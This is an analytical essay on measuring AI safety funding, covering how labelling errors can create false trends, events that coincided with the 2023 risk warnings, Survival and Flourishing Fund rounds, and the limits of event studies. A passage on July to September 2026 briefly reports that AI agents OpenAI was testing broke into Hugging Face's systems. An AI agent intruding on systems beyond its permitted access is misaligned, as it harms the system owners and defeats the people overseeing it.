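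In the analysis, 68 per cent of the $28 million, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. The remaining $9 million or so was projected to reach $10.8 million for the full year, which implies that the data covered about ten months. Scaling the whole total to a full year gives roughly $34 million. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports roughly $50 million in commitments to technical research, about half of it for benchmarks of AI agents. The remaining gap of $16 million probably reflects a mixture of classification and missing grants, since the funder warned that its database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work.

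Coefficient Giving's $168 million covers a still broader range of work. If it is based on the same accounts as the $50 million, security and fieldbuilding made up $118 million, or 70 per cent of the total. It also exceeds McAleese's 2024 estimate for the entire field, which was $111.2 million including government programmes and OpenAI's grants to outside researchers. His figures for other funders also have scope problems. He counted $13.2 million of AI safety grants out of a total of $19.86 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the fund's homepage gives $41 million for all causes in the same year, so the $19.86 million and $41 million totals must cover different sets of grants.

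These choices can reverse a trend. When evaluations are excluded, the LessWrong analysis shows technical grants falling 83 per cent, from $62.1 million in 2022 to the projected $10.8 million in 2024. Its author worried that evaluations would reveal dangerous systems without stopping anyone from building them. That is a reason to exclude them, but a funder might consider them the most useful safety work. Comparing the $62.1 million with Coefficient's $168 million would instead show funding growing 2.7 times, but those figures come from two series that measure different things. The 83 per cent fall is based on one definition throughout, though it depends on a contestable view of evaluations.

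Adding ARENA's 2024 grant back to the category it left would close only about 1 per cent of the gap behind the 83 per cent fall from 2023 to 2024. A single reclassified grant rarely changes a total of this size much, but many small errors in the same direction, or one very large error, could.

### How labelling errors create a rise

Two numbers describe a classifier, whether it is a person, a keyword search or a language model. Its sensitivity is the share of true AI safety grants that it labels as AI safety. Its specificity is the share of other grants that it correctly leaves out. The share of grants that it labels as AI safety is then

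observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first term counts grants correctly labelled as AI safety, and the second counts grants wrongly labelled that way. Suppose, for illustration, that a database holds 1,000 grants from before an event such as the Bletchley summit and 1,000 from after it, with 100 AI safety grants in each period. Suppose also that the classifier's sensitivity rises from 0.70 to 0.85 after the event, and its specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.95.

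| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants labelled as AI safety | 0.70 × 100 = 70 | 0.85 × 100 = 85 |
| Other grants labelled as AI safety | 0.02 × 900 = 18 | 0.05 × 900 = 45 |
| Observed share | 8.8% | 13.0% |

The observed share rises by 48 per cent, although only the classification errors have changed. Almost two-thirds of the apparent increase comes from grants wrongly classified as AI safety. AI safety grants are rare in this database, so a small loss of specificity across the 900 other grants adds more to the count than a large gain in sensitivity across the 100 AI safety grants. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the problem, because it falls only from 95.2 per cent before the event to 94.0 per cent after it.

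If both error rates had stayed constant, the classifier could not have created a rise. The observed change in share would equal the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.68 for the earlier classifier. A true increase from 10 to 15 per cent would appear as one from 8.8 to 12.2 per cent, so the researcher would understate the growth but get its direction right. When error rates differ between the groups or periods being compared, however, which statisticians call differential misclassification, the errors can create a change, hide one or reverse it.

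A researcher who knows the error rates can undo the damage. Rearranging the formula gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Before the event this gives (0.088 − 0.02) ÷ 0.68 = 0.10, and after it (0.130 − 0.05) ÷ 0.80 = 0.10, so the apparent rise disappears.

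The correction works only with the right error rates for each period. A researcher who measured them once, on grants from before the event, and applied them to both periods would get (0.130 − 0.02) ÷ 0.68, or 16.2 per cent, for the later period. The false rise would then be 62 per cent, which is worse than making no correction. The result is also sensitive to small errors in these rates. If the later specificity were really 0.93 rather than 0.95, the corrected share would be 7.7 per cent, and AI safety's share would appear to have fallen.

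### Why errors may change when the public discussion does

A well-publicised warning could plausibly raise sensitivity and lower specificity at the same time, as in the example. Once "AI safety" becomes a familiar phrase, applicants who were already working on the control of advanced AI have more reason to use it, so a classifier catches more of their grants. Applicants who work on ordinary robustness or medical software may also borrow the phrase, especially if they think funders are looking for it, so the classifier wrongly includes more of their grants. The warning would then have changed how people describe projects without changing which projects receive money. This is hard to tell from real growth because it begins just when a researcher expects funding to respond.

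Funders change their vocabulary too. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team used to be called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), and the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund is called the Transformative AI Fund. A search for "AI" would miss the first name and find the second, even for two grants to the same kind of project. New names can also reduce the count. Schmidt Sciences now runs its AI safety programme as Science of Trustworthy AI, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. A search for "AI safety" would find less of this work after the name changes.

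Open Philanthropy saw less political appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, and noted that the French summit, which followed those in Britain and South Korea, dropped "safety" from its name. Someone applying for government money might therefore have called a project "safety" in 2023 but called the same project "security" in 2025. The labelling error can run in different directions in different years and for different funders, so a single adjustment for the whole period will not remove it.

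Some changes in vocabulary reflect changes in the work. A robustness researcher who starts calling her project AI safety may also have begun to test whether language models deceive their users. The coder has to check the planned experiments to find out, and a one-sentence grant description may not contain enough detail for that. The public descriptions of ARENA are about one sentence long.

### Errors in dollars

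So far the calculation has counted grants, but the debate is about money. McAleese found that the median AI safety grant from Open Philanthropy was about $257,000 while the average was $1.67 million, so a few large grants account for much of the total.

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants, ten of them for AI safety. Nine of those ten are worth $1 million each and the other is worth $21 million. The 90 grants for other causes are worth $1 million each, so AI safety receives $30 million out of $120 million, or 25 per cent. A classifier that misses any one of the AI safety grants has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, but the observed share of money is 24.2 per cent if it misses a small grant and 7.5 per cent if it misses the large one. If the classifier missed the large grant one year and caught every AI safety grant in the same mix the next, AI safety's share of the money would appear to more than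 triple.

Real grants are even more uneven. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant for Resolution is more than 17 times the value of all the grants BlueDot Impact lists combined, so misclassifying it would distort the total more than misclassifying every BlueDot grant. Government programmes create the same problem. In 2022 Britain's main research funding body announced £117 million, about $150 million, for doctoral training in AI, in areas that included health, defence and agriculture as well as responsible and trustworthy AI. Counting all of it as AI safety would add more to the 2022 total than everything Open Philanthropy gave to the field that year.

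Sensitivity and specificity therefore have to be calculated by dollar value as well as by number of grants. Dollar sensitivity is the value of the AI safety grants a classifier finds, divided by the value of all true AI safety grants. It can be 30 per cent when sensitivity by number of grants is 90 per cent, as with the missed $21 million grant.

### Reducing the errors

The easiest safeguard is a written codebook that researchers finish before they calculate any totals and then apply to every year. It should include rules for borderline cases. For example, it might include the protection of AI systems against theft, exclude medical uses of AI, and divide general support according to the recipient's budget at the time of the grant. If the researchers publish their label for each grant, others who prefer different rules can recalculate the totals.

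Coders should not know when a grant was made, because someone who expects safety funding to rise after 2023 may count more of the ambiguous grants from those years as safety work. Before coding starts, someone else should hide the dates, remove other clues to the period, such as a mention of ChatGPT or a programme's newest name, and shuffle the years together. This stops the coder's expectations from adding to the apparent shift, although changes in applicants' vocabulary can still contribute to it.

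Two people should label each grant independently. Raw agreement between them can look better than it is when most grants are obviously about something else. Suppose each coder labels 10 per cent of 1,000 grants as AI safety and they agree on 95 per cent of the whole list. They would agree on 82 per cent by chance alone (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes this part:

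kappa = (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.72

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the sample with a kappa of 0.72, at least one coder classified 125 grants as AI safety, but both did so for only 75. Calculating kappa separately for each period would show whether the grants had become harder to classify, but not whether the coders were right, since two people can make the same mistake.

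Reading every grant is practical for the largest private funder, Coefficient. The bulletin counts 232 grants in Coefficient's two funds for 2025. Two people could read them all in a few days, and that year would then need no statistical correction. Automatic labelling is more useful for science agencies, whose databases contain many thousands of abstracts.

Language models can label those abstracts cheaply, but published tests suggest that the labels need checking. *Automated Paper Screening for Clinical Reviews Using Large Language Models* (Guo, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI models on more than 24,000 titles and abstracts from six medical reviews. The models kept 76 per cent of the papers that belonged in the reviews and rejected 91 per cent of those that did not. In a database where 10 per cent of grants were for AI safety, a classifier with those rates would label 15.7 per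 cent as AI safety, and more than half of those labels would be wrong. Human screeners had trouble too, and two working independently reached a kappa of only 0.46. Newer models are probably more accurate, and medical papers are only a rough guide to AI grants, but researchers would still need to measure a better model's errors in each period. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) showed that labels that are 80 to 90 per cent accurate can produce substantial bias when researchers treat them as correct.

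Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, combines the model's labels with a smaller set of careful human ones. The researcher picks grants for checking at random, with a known probability for each, and replaces each checked label with

corrected label = model's label + (human label − model's label) ÷ probability of checking

AI safety grants are labeled 1 and all others 0. Unchecked grants keep the model's label. Suppose the researcher checks one grant in five and finds a false alarm, a grant the model labeled 1 that should be 0. Its corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.2, or −4. That value makes no sense for a single grant, but for each false alarm the researcher finds, on average four similar ones go unchecked and still count as 1, so the −4 cancels them. If the human labels are right, the corrected labels therefore average out to the true share, however poor the model is. Researchers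 can also use the corrected labels in a regression, for example to test whether the share changed after a summit.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies similar reasoning. In its simplest form, it takes the model's estimated share for the whole database and subtracts the model's average error in a random, hand-checked sample. In the earlier example, the classifier overstated the later share by 3.0 percentage points and understated the earlier share by 1.2, so both corrected shares would again be about 10 per cent. With 200 checked grants, the 95 per cent margin of error for the later share would be about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.2 if the researcher used only the 200 human labels.

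Detecting a change requires checking more grants than estimating a single share does. With 200 grants checked in each period, the margin of error on the difference between the two shares is about 4.5 points, slightly larger than the false rise of 4.2 points that the correction is meant to remove. With 800 in each, it falls to about 2.3 points. The samples have to come from both periods because a sample from before the event contains no information about how applicants wrote afterwards.

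To measure a shift in dollars rather than in the number of grants, the researcher should weight each corrected label by the grant's size and check larger grants with a higher probability. They should check every grant above a few million dollars, so that a mislabelled $160 million award doesn't decide the result. They can then check a small sample of the small grants, since even a high error rate among them would misclassify little money.

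## Which other changes coincided with the public warnings about AI risk?

Even if careful classification showed AI safety funding rising after a public warning, the warning would be only one of many events at about that time. Between November 2022 and December 2023, a major donor went bankrupt, the largest funder regained part of a steep loss in its assets, and OpenAI released two products that changed what many people thought AI could do. Any of these could have changed funding without a warning.

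### A calendar of the main events

The table sorts events by what they gave a funder. Capability evidence is information about what AI systems can do, and expert testimony is information about what well-informed people believe. Emphasis covers attention and wording. Money covers a funder's own budget and the gaps other funders leave.

| Date | Event | What it mainly supplied |
|---|---|---|
| During 2022 | Open Philanthropy's assets fall by about half | Less money |
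| 11 November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX files for bankruptcy, which ends its Future Fund | Less money |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Capability evidence, emphasis |
| Early 2023 | Open Philanthropy lifts a pause on new commitments to work on catastrophic risks | More money |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Capability evidence |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models | Expert testimony, emphasis |
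| 29 March 2023 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, argues in Time magazine for shutting it down | Emphasis |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy awards the Center for AI Safety $4.0 million | More money |
| 24 April 2023 | Britain announces £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce | More money |
| Early May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google and warns about AI | Expert testimony |
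| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | Expert testimony, emphasis |
| 25 October 2023 | The Frontier Model Forum announces a $10 million safety fund | More money |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | Emphasis |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and AI companies meet at Bletchley Park | Emphasis |
| 14 December 2023 | OpenAI announces $10 million in grants for outside safety research | More money |

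How much a funder learned from a release depended on what it already knew, and reactions differed even within one organisation. Berger says that the rapid advances made him think AI was more important, but that some of his colleagues had expected them and were less surprised.

The warning that accompanied Hinton's departure was informative to funders because he had spent decades building the technology. Yudkowsky's article was also a warning, but it mainly brought a familiar argument to a much larger audience.

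The executive order and the Bletchley summit are the hardest changes to place under the four headings. They brought official attention to AI risk, but they also created a sudden need among officials for research on how to test and regulate AI models. A funder who responded to that need was responding to tractability, as in the example of the policy institute whose unused draft finds readers.

### How a new model can affect funding

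The release of GPT-4 could have increased funding in at least four ways. One is that a funder may have tried the model, found it more capable than expected and raised their estimate of the danger. That would be a risk update, and it could have happened without any letter or summit.

GPT-4's release could also have affected funding through the warnings. Researchers saw the model, became worried and signed an open letter, which then reached the funder. The letter could have changed the funder's beliefs or only made the danger harder to ignore. The signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so they could hardly have made that request without its release.

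New models also give researchers new things to study. Berger reports that Open Philanthropy responded to the wave of releases by inviting proposals for tests of AI agents and for studies of how language models might affect society. A funder could pay for this work without changing its estimate of the risk from AI. And a release can raise the value of technology shares, which gives some donors more to spend.

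GPT-4 confounds estimates of the pause letter's effect on funding because it helped cause the letter and could also have raised funding in other ways. If funding rose after the letter, comparing the months before and after it would count any increase GPT-4 caused in those other ways as an effect of the letter.

Some people also learned what GPT-4 could do before its release on 14 March. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had already tested the model, and anyone who knew about the tests could have changed their mind before that date. In its first round of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $3,247,000 for the center's evaluations team, the largest single grant in that round. The grant list doesn't include reasons, so the recommenders may have been reacting to GPT-4, to the growing need for such tests or to something else.

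### Eight days apart

GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared eight days apart, and quarterly funding data are far too coarse to separate them. A researcher might try to do so with a simple model of funding per quarter, F:

F = a + b × G + c × L

Here a is the normal level of funding, G is the share of the quarter in which GPT-4 was available, and L is the share in which the letter was public. The researcher wants to estimate b, the effect of the model, and c, the effect of the letter. G and L are both 0 until the end of 2022 and both 1 from April 2023, so the researcher can estimate only the sum of b and c from those quarters. If funding rose by $20 million a quarter, GPT-4 could have added all of it, the letter could have added all of it, or GPT-4 could have added $30 million while the letter reduced funding by $10 million.

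Only data from the first quarter of 2023 could separate the effects of GPT-4 and the letter. GPT-4 was available for the last 18 of the quarter's 90 days and the letter for the last 10, so G is 0.20 and L is 0.11. Because the two differ by only eight days, an extra $1 million of grants in that quarter, for whatever reason, would raise the estimate of b by $11.25 million (90 ÷ 8) and lower the estimate of c by the same amount. One extra grant of $1.67 million, the average for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, would move each estimate by almost $19 million, which is nearly the whole effect in the example.

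Daily data would not help much in separating the effects of GPT-4 and the letter. Some grants take months longer to investigate than others, so some grants prompted by GPT-4 would arrive after some prompted by the letter.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran its rounds twice a year in this period, so its data are coarser still. SFF announced a total of $10 million for the second half of 2022 and $21 million for the first half of 2023. FTX's collapse, the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the pause letter all fell within those two half-years. The total for the second half of 2023 was again about $21 million, but that figure includes Lightspeed Grants. Without Lightspeed, SFF recommended $9.16 million, slightly less than a year earlier (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The totals therefore show a lasting response to the spring's events only if Lightspeed is counted as part of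 that response.

### Why controlling for capability may not help

Controlling for AI capability as a confounder means comparing periods in which AI was equally capable but the warnings differed. The pause letter came eight days after GPT-4, and this single pair of events offers almost nothing to compare. Even with more events, a researcher would have to choose a measure of capability, and that choice could change the answer a great deal.

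Suppose a new model adds $10 million to yearly funding through routes that don't involve a warning. The model also prompts a letter, whose true effect is to add another $6 million. Of that, $4 million comes from funders who read the letter and conclude that AI is more capable than they had thought, and $2 million comes from attention alone.

| What the researcher controls for | Estimated effect of the letter |
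|---|---|
| Nothing | $16 million |
| Test scores that capture half of the model's separate effect | $11 million |
| Funders' own beliefs about capability, assuming these explain all of the model's separate effect | $2 million |

Controlling for public test scores leaves some confounding, because the scores don't capture what funders learn by using a model or talking to its developers. Funders' beliefs are a closer measure of what drives their decisions, but the letter changed some of those beliefs, so controlling for them removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure. An estimate of $2 million would be right for the effect of attention alone, provided nothing else had changed, but too low for the letter's total effect.

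### Two shocks to the money supply

The fall in Open Philanthropy's assets and the collapse of FTX both reduced the money available just before the public warnings began, for reasons unrelated to what people believed about AI. FTX filed for bankruptcy 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a comparison of 2022 with 2023 combines the effects of both events.

The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. Open Philanthropy committed about $119 million that year, by the earliest count, so FTX provided about a fifth of the two funders' combined giving. If Open Philanthropy had kept its giving steady in 2023, the loss of FTX's grants would have reduced the combined total by about a fifth, which could have hidden a moderate response by other donors to the warnings.

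Looking at Open Philanthropy alone creates a different problem, because it stepped in to help some Future Fund recipients that had hired staff or made plans based on grants that never arrived or that they had to return. In Open Philanthropy's database, a rescue grant from the spring of 2023 looks like new interest in AI safety, although it may only have kept an existing project going.

The gap also strengthened Open Philanthropy's case for spending more, because Berger and his colleagues had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Open Philanthropy had paused new commitments to work on catastrophic risks and lifted the pause early in 2023. Some of the commitments it made that spring may therefore have been delayed from the winter.

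The fall in assets could have made AI look like a higher priority. Berger explains that Open Philanthropy's global health opportunities are similar in cost-effectiveness and close to its funding threshold, so raising the threshold slightly rules out many of them. Opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks vary far more, so the same change rules out fewer. If a funder with less money cut its health grants from $500 million to $300 million and its catastrophic-risk grants from $100 million to $90 million, the share going to catastrophic risks would rise from 17 to 23 per cent. This would happen even though the funder spent less on those risks and hadn't changed its mind about any danger.

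Open Philanthropy raised its threshold for catastrophic-risk grants after the FTX collapse. By its own account, those grants did not increase much in 2023, and most of that year's expansion was in staff. A hiring round begun in 2023 would mainly affect grants from 2024 onwards. A researcher who found an increase in 2024 could attribute it to the warnings, the funding gap left by FTX or the recovery in Open Philanthropy's assets, because all three came before the new staff made any grants.

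### Funding that came before the warnings

Funding can also lead to warnings. In April 2023, one to two months before the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, Open Philanthropy awarded it $4.0 million in general support, which the center could spend as it liked. A one-sentence statement costs little to publish, so the center might well have done so without the grant, but the money helped pay for the organisation that gathered the signatures.

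Berger lists the statement among the 2023 developments in which Open Philanthropy's funding played a role, "sometimes modest", and says that other grantees contributed to the Bletchley summit and the American executive order. If he is right, years with more funding would tend to precede years with more warnings, even if the warnings had no effect on funders. A funder that had already decided to expand might also pay for both advocacy and research at once. The advocacy would produce a public event within months, while some of the research grants would take longer to arrange and would look like a response to the event.

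Annual totals make it harder to separate the effect of the warnings from other changes, because they count all of 2023 as the year of the warnings. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for April 2023 include $4.0 million for the Center for AI Safety, $6.9 million for Epoch AI and $245,000 for a training programme hosted by Conjecture. These three grants total about $11.1 million, or 24 per cent of its roughly $46 million for the year, and all preceded the extinction statement. Because grant investigations take a long time, some were probably under discussion before GPT-4's release too.

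The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter in March 2023 and was a funder in SFF's second round later that year. The grants listed under its name total $1.55 million, or 17 per cent of what the round recommended excluding Lightspeed. The institute was already concerned about AI risk before it published the letter, and that concern is the more likely cause of both the letter and the grants.

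The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists $22,000 in grants to the Center for AI Safety in the first round of 2023 and $909,000 in the second, about 41 times as much. General growth in SFF's grants can't explain the increase, because the total for all recipients fell over the same period if Lightspeed's grants are left out. At first sight, this looks like strong evidence that the extinction statement brought in money.

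The statement may have helped by showing that the center could assemble an impressive list of names. However, SFF changes its assessors regularly and designed its process to favour projects that excite at least one of them, so a single new enthusiast could produce a large grant. The center had also just received $4.0 million from Open Philanthropy, so the first round's assessors may have thought it needed little more. One recipient's grants in two rounds aren't enough to choose between these explanations.

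### July to September 2026

Three years later, a similar set of events occurred within one quarter. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI published a technical report on it in August. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also appeared in July. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It began releasing the model to selected organisations on 3 September.

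None of the 2023 events was comparable to the intrusion. It provided evidence of what AI agents can do and how they behave when nobody intends them to cause harm, which gave funders a good reason to raise their estimates of the danger. But the incident was also frightening news, and the letter and the new model kept the subject in public view, so attention to AI risk grew at the same time as the evidence.

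Large sums moved in the same months. Coefficient Giving announced its $160 million grant to Resolution in July and committed $352 million in August. The *AI safety funder bulletin* adds several new programmes:

- In July, Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a process in which several donors share a panel of evaluators.
- On 9 September, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI safety organisations between $200,000 and more than $200 million.
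- On 14 September, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years.
- On 30 September, SFF published the recommendations of its main round.

A chart of quarterly funding would show these grants as a single jump coinciding with the intrusion, the letter and the new model. Some of the funding was probably under consideration before any of the public events. If Coefficient followed its usual schedule for complex grants, it began looking at Resolution in the first months of the year, though it sometimes decides much faster. Beckers had been funding AI safety since co-founding his foundation in 2023, so his September commitment expanded his existing support.

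The funding for Lightcone Commons is more plausibly a response to the summer's events. Its organisers first expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, but by November they expected about $45 million. However, Jaan Tallinn had offered $10 million if other funders matched it, so a single new donor could also release his money. The Long-Term Future Fund contributed about $2 million because it was closing. The expected stock-market listings of AI companies may also have encouraged donors. The higher forecast came after the Hugging Face incident, but the public record doesn't show how much of the increase the incident caused.

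### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's new donor

SFF's main round in 2026 is unusually informative because its total can be split by donor. The bulletin lists $63.13 million in recommended funding for the round, up 84 per cent from the $34.33 million listed for 2025 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) | Change |
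|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 34.33 | 34.10 | −0.23 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | 0 | 29.03 | +29.03 |
| Total | 34.33 | 63.13 | +28.80 |

Moskovitz's money slightly exceeds the whole increase. Tallinn recommended almost exactly as much as the year before, and the small fall in his figure is less than the $1.45 million by which SFF revised the round's total in the first two weeks. The increase therefore came from adding a donor, and it isn't evidence that the existing donor became much more worried about AI during 2026.

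The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) held rounds with more than one funder before 2026, although the bulletin calls the 2026 round the first. SFF's records list grants from Jed McCaleb and from the Casey and Family Foundation in the second round of 2021. The Future of Life Institute joined Tallinn in 2023. In a special round on computer hardware in 2024, the institute gave $1.0 million and Blake Borgeson gave $400,000. Tallinn was the only funder of the main round in 2024, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and again in 2025. The 2026 round stands out for the size of Moskovitz's contribution, which was 46 per cent of the round and about three times the size of the entire second round of 2021.

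Tallinn might have funded some of the projects Moskovitz supported if Moskovitz had not taken part, and this arithmetic doesn't account for that. In 2025 Tallinn was the only SFF donor to FAR AI, a research organisation, and the fund recommended $919,000 for it. In 2026 his share fell to $104,000 and Moskovitz's was $771,000, so FAR AI received slightly less in total. Over the same period Tallinn's support for METR, which measures what AI models can do, rose from $548,000 to $2.2 million. Moskovitz's arrival may have freed Tallinn to spend more elsewhere. If Tallinn would otherwise have covered $5 million of Moskovitz's grants, Moskovitz added about $24 million to the round rather than $29 million.

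Tallinn's steady total also leaves out money he offered separately in 2026. Besides the $10 million for Lightcone Commons, he promised at least $5 million for a prize that would reward AI companies for inspecting each other's security. He may well have become more worried and put the extra money into these offers.

Moskovitz had already funded AI safety before he first gave through SFF. If he would otherwise have given the $29.03 million through Coefficient Giving, his decision to use SFF did not increase the field's total funding. Some of the money also went to other causes, including $1.9 million to two organisations working on longer human lifespans, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and Less Death.

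The timing is consistent with a response to the summer's events but doesn't establish one. Applications closed on 22 April, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had announced, so the projects predate the Hugging Face incident. A copy of the call on the grants site Granted AI names only Tallinn as a funder and gives an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Moskovitz apparently joined between then and 30 September, though he could have agreed earlier without SFF saying so. The round far exceeded the estimate, but this is weak evidence that funders changed their minds late, because SFF often exceeds its estimates. The first round of 2023 distributed $21 million against an estimate of $10 million, and the 2025 round exceeded the top of its range by more than 70 per cent with Tallinn as its only funder.

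SFF's method adds another possible explanation. Its assessors estimate how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant, and the funders state how much to defer to each assessor. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, and the funders can adjust the result. The assessors in the Freedom Track, one of three panels, recommended $13.99 million in 2025 and $31.22 million in 2026, an increase that accounts for 60 per cent of the round's growth. A donor who trusted those assessors could have given more because he liked their choices, even if his view of AI's dangers had not changed.

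Moskovitz may have joined because he thought the danger had grown, because AI was constantly in the news, because he had more money, or because he wanted judgements from outside Coefficient. SFF's grant list does not include his reasons. Knowing when he agreed would help narrow them down, since a decision made before July could not have been a reaction to the Hugging Face incident. His total giving by all routes in 2025 and 2026 would show whether the $29.03 million was new money for AI safety.

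## Can an event study measure the effect of the extinction statement or the Bletchley summit?

An event study based on public grant records can't measure the effect of either event. Grant decisions take months, a few large awards dominate every total, and some of the money announced after the extinction statement came from budgets officials had already set. Bletchley is harder still to study because the government that hosted the summit was also one of the main spenders. Event studies work much better in financial markets, and comparing the two settings helps identify the data a useful study of grants would need.

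### How the design works

An event study compares what happened around a dated event with what a researcher would have expected without it. For AI safety funding, the steps would be:

1. Fix the event date, which is 30 May 2023 for the extinction statement and 1 November 2023 for Bletchley.
2. Choose an outcome, such as the dollars that one funder commits each quarter.
3. Choose a window, meaning the period around the event in which it could plausibly have affected the outcome. Complex grants can take half a year to investigate, so the window should extend at least a year past the event.
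4. Estimate the expected path, which is the funding that would have come without the event. The simplest method extends the earlier trend, and a better one also uses funders whom the event did not affect.
5. Subtract the expected path from actual funding to get the gap.
6. Work out how often gaps of that size appear when there was no event.

A basic equation for one funder and one event is

F_t = a + g × t + Σ β_k × D_k,t + e_t

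- F_t is funding in quarter t.
- a is the starting level of funding and g is its normal growth per quarter, so a + g × t is the expected path.
- D_k,t is 1 if quarter t comes k quarters after the event, and 0 otherwise. Terms with a negative k are called leads, and the others are called lags.
- β_k is the gap between actual and expected funding k quarters after the event.
- e_t is every other influence on funding in that quarter.

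The sum runs over the whole window, for example from k = −4 to k = 8, and the quarters outside the window determine a and g. If expected funding in the last quarter of 2023, two quarters after the statement, is $14 million and the funder commits $23 million, then β_2 is $9 million. That gap is striking if funding outside the window usually falls within $3 million of the trend line, but it means very little if funding often misses the line by $20 million.

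The leads test whether funding was already above its expected path before the event. If it was, either the funder anticipated the event or something else was increasing its spending.

With one funder and one event, each D_k,t equals 1 in only one quarter. The estimate of β_2 therefore includes the effect of everything unusual about its quarter, including any large grant that happened to be ready. Researchers usually deal with this by averaging over many events, or over many places that experienced the same kind of event at different times, so that unrelated influences tend to cancel out. They can't do that here because there was only one extinction statement.

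### The extinction statement

A quarterly study of the statement would use April to June 2023 as the event quarter. Earlier in that quarter, 36 days before the statement, ministers promised £100 million for Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, so the study would wrongly attribute that money to the statement. The sum would also be far larger than any private grant in the total.

Monthly data would move the Taskforce into the leads, but April is also too late a date for the decision. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* mentions that ministers had already announced the Taskforce in March, as part of a review of foreign and security policy. Safety was only one of their aims. They also wanted Britain to have its own capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and businesses and public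 services to use them. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure for these models and on procurement for public services. A researcher with perfect dates would still have to decide how much of the £100 million counts as AI safety funding.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a clearer example of a funder that made its decision before the statement and its grants afterwards. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, supports research on making machine-learning systems safe. According to *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a LessWrong post, NSF published the call for proposals after a year of negotiation, so the talks began in about February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release. The call itself, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), set the budget and both deadlines.

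| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About February 2022 | Negotiations over the programme begin |
| 27 February 2023 | NSF publishes the call, with $10 million for each of two financial years |
| 26 May 2023 | First deadline for proposals |
| 30 May 2023 | The extinction statement appears |
| 31 October 2023 | NSF announces the first awards, worth $10.9 million |
| 16 January 2024 | Second deadline for proposals |

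NSF had fixed the budget for the awards three months before the statement, and applicants had submitted their proposals at least four days before it. The first awards came five months after the statement, about when a researcher might expect a funder's response to appear. The statement could still have influenced which proposals the reviewers chose, or how far NSF exceeded its plan. NSF listed 11 projects, compared with about nine expected, and spent $0.9 million more than the $10 million it had set aside. Even if the statement caused all of that excess, it would account for only 8 per cent of the money awarded.

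In a study of Bletchley, the same awards would look like anticipation of the summit, because NSF (2023) announced them the day before it opened. They had probably been settled at least a month earlier, since the US government's fiscal year ended on 30 September.

People misread the timing even without statistics. One commenter on the LessWrong post took the call and the publicity around Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as signs that AI safety was becoming a mainstream concern. The chatbot had appeared only that month, about a year after the negotiations began.

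Public events could still have changed what researchers proposed to study. One of the 11 projects, at Harvard, concerns the safety of generative AI, and its summary mentions ChatGPT. The release of ChatGPT could hardly have influenced the original plan for the programme, but it may have influenced the content of the research, and a study of funding totals would not detect that.

The statement could also have affected the number of proposals at the second deadline. An increase would be only weak evidence of more interest among applicants, because they had about three months to prepare for the first deadline and almost 11 for the second. It would not necessarily mean that funders were more interested.

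### The Bletchley summit

Months before the Bletchley summit, Britain had already funded much of what appeared there. When the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the Taskforce in June 2023, he was already looking ahead to the summit. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* also confirms that the £100 million dated from April. In November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the Institute would continue the Taskforce's safety research and testing, while the technology department would keep the Taskforce's work on public-sector uses and national capability. A database that lists the Institute's budget under November 2023 may therefore make money from April look like an effect of the summit.

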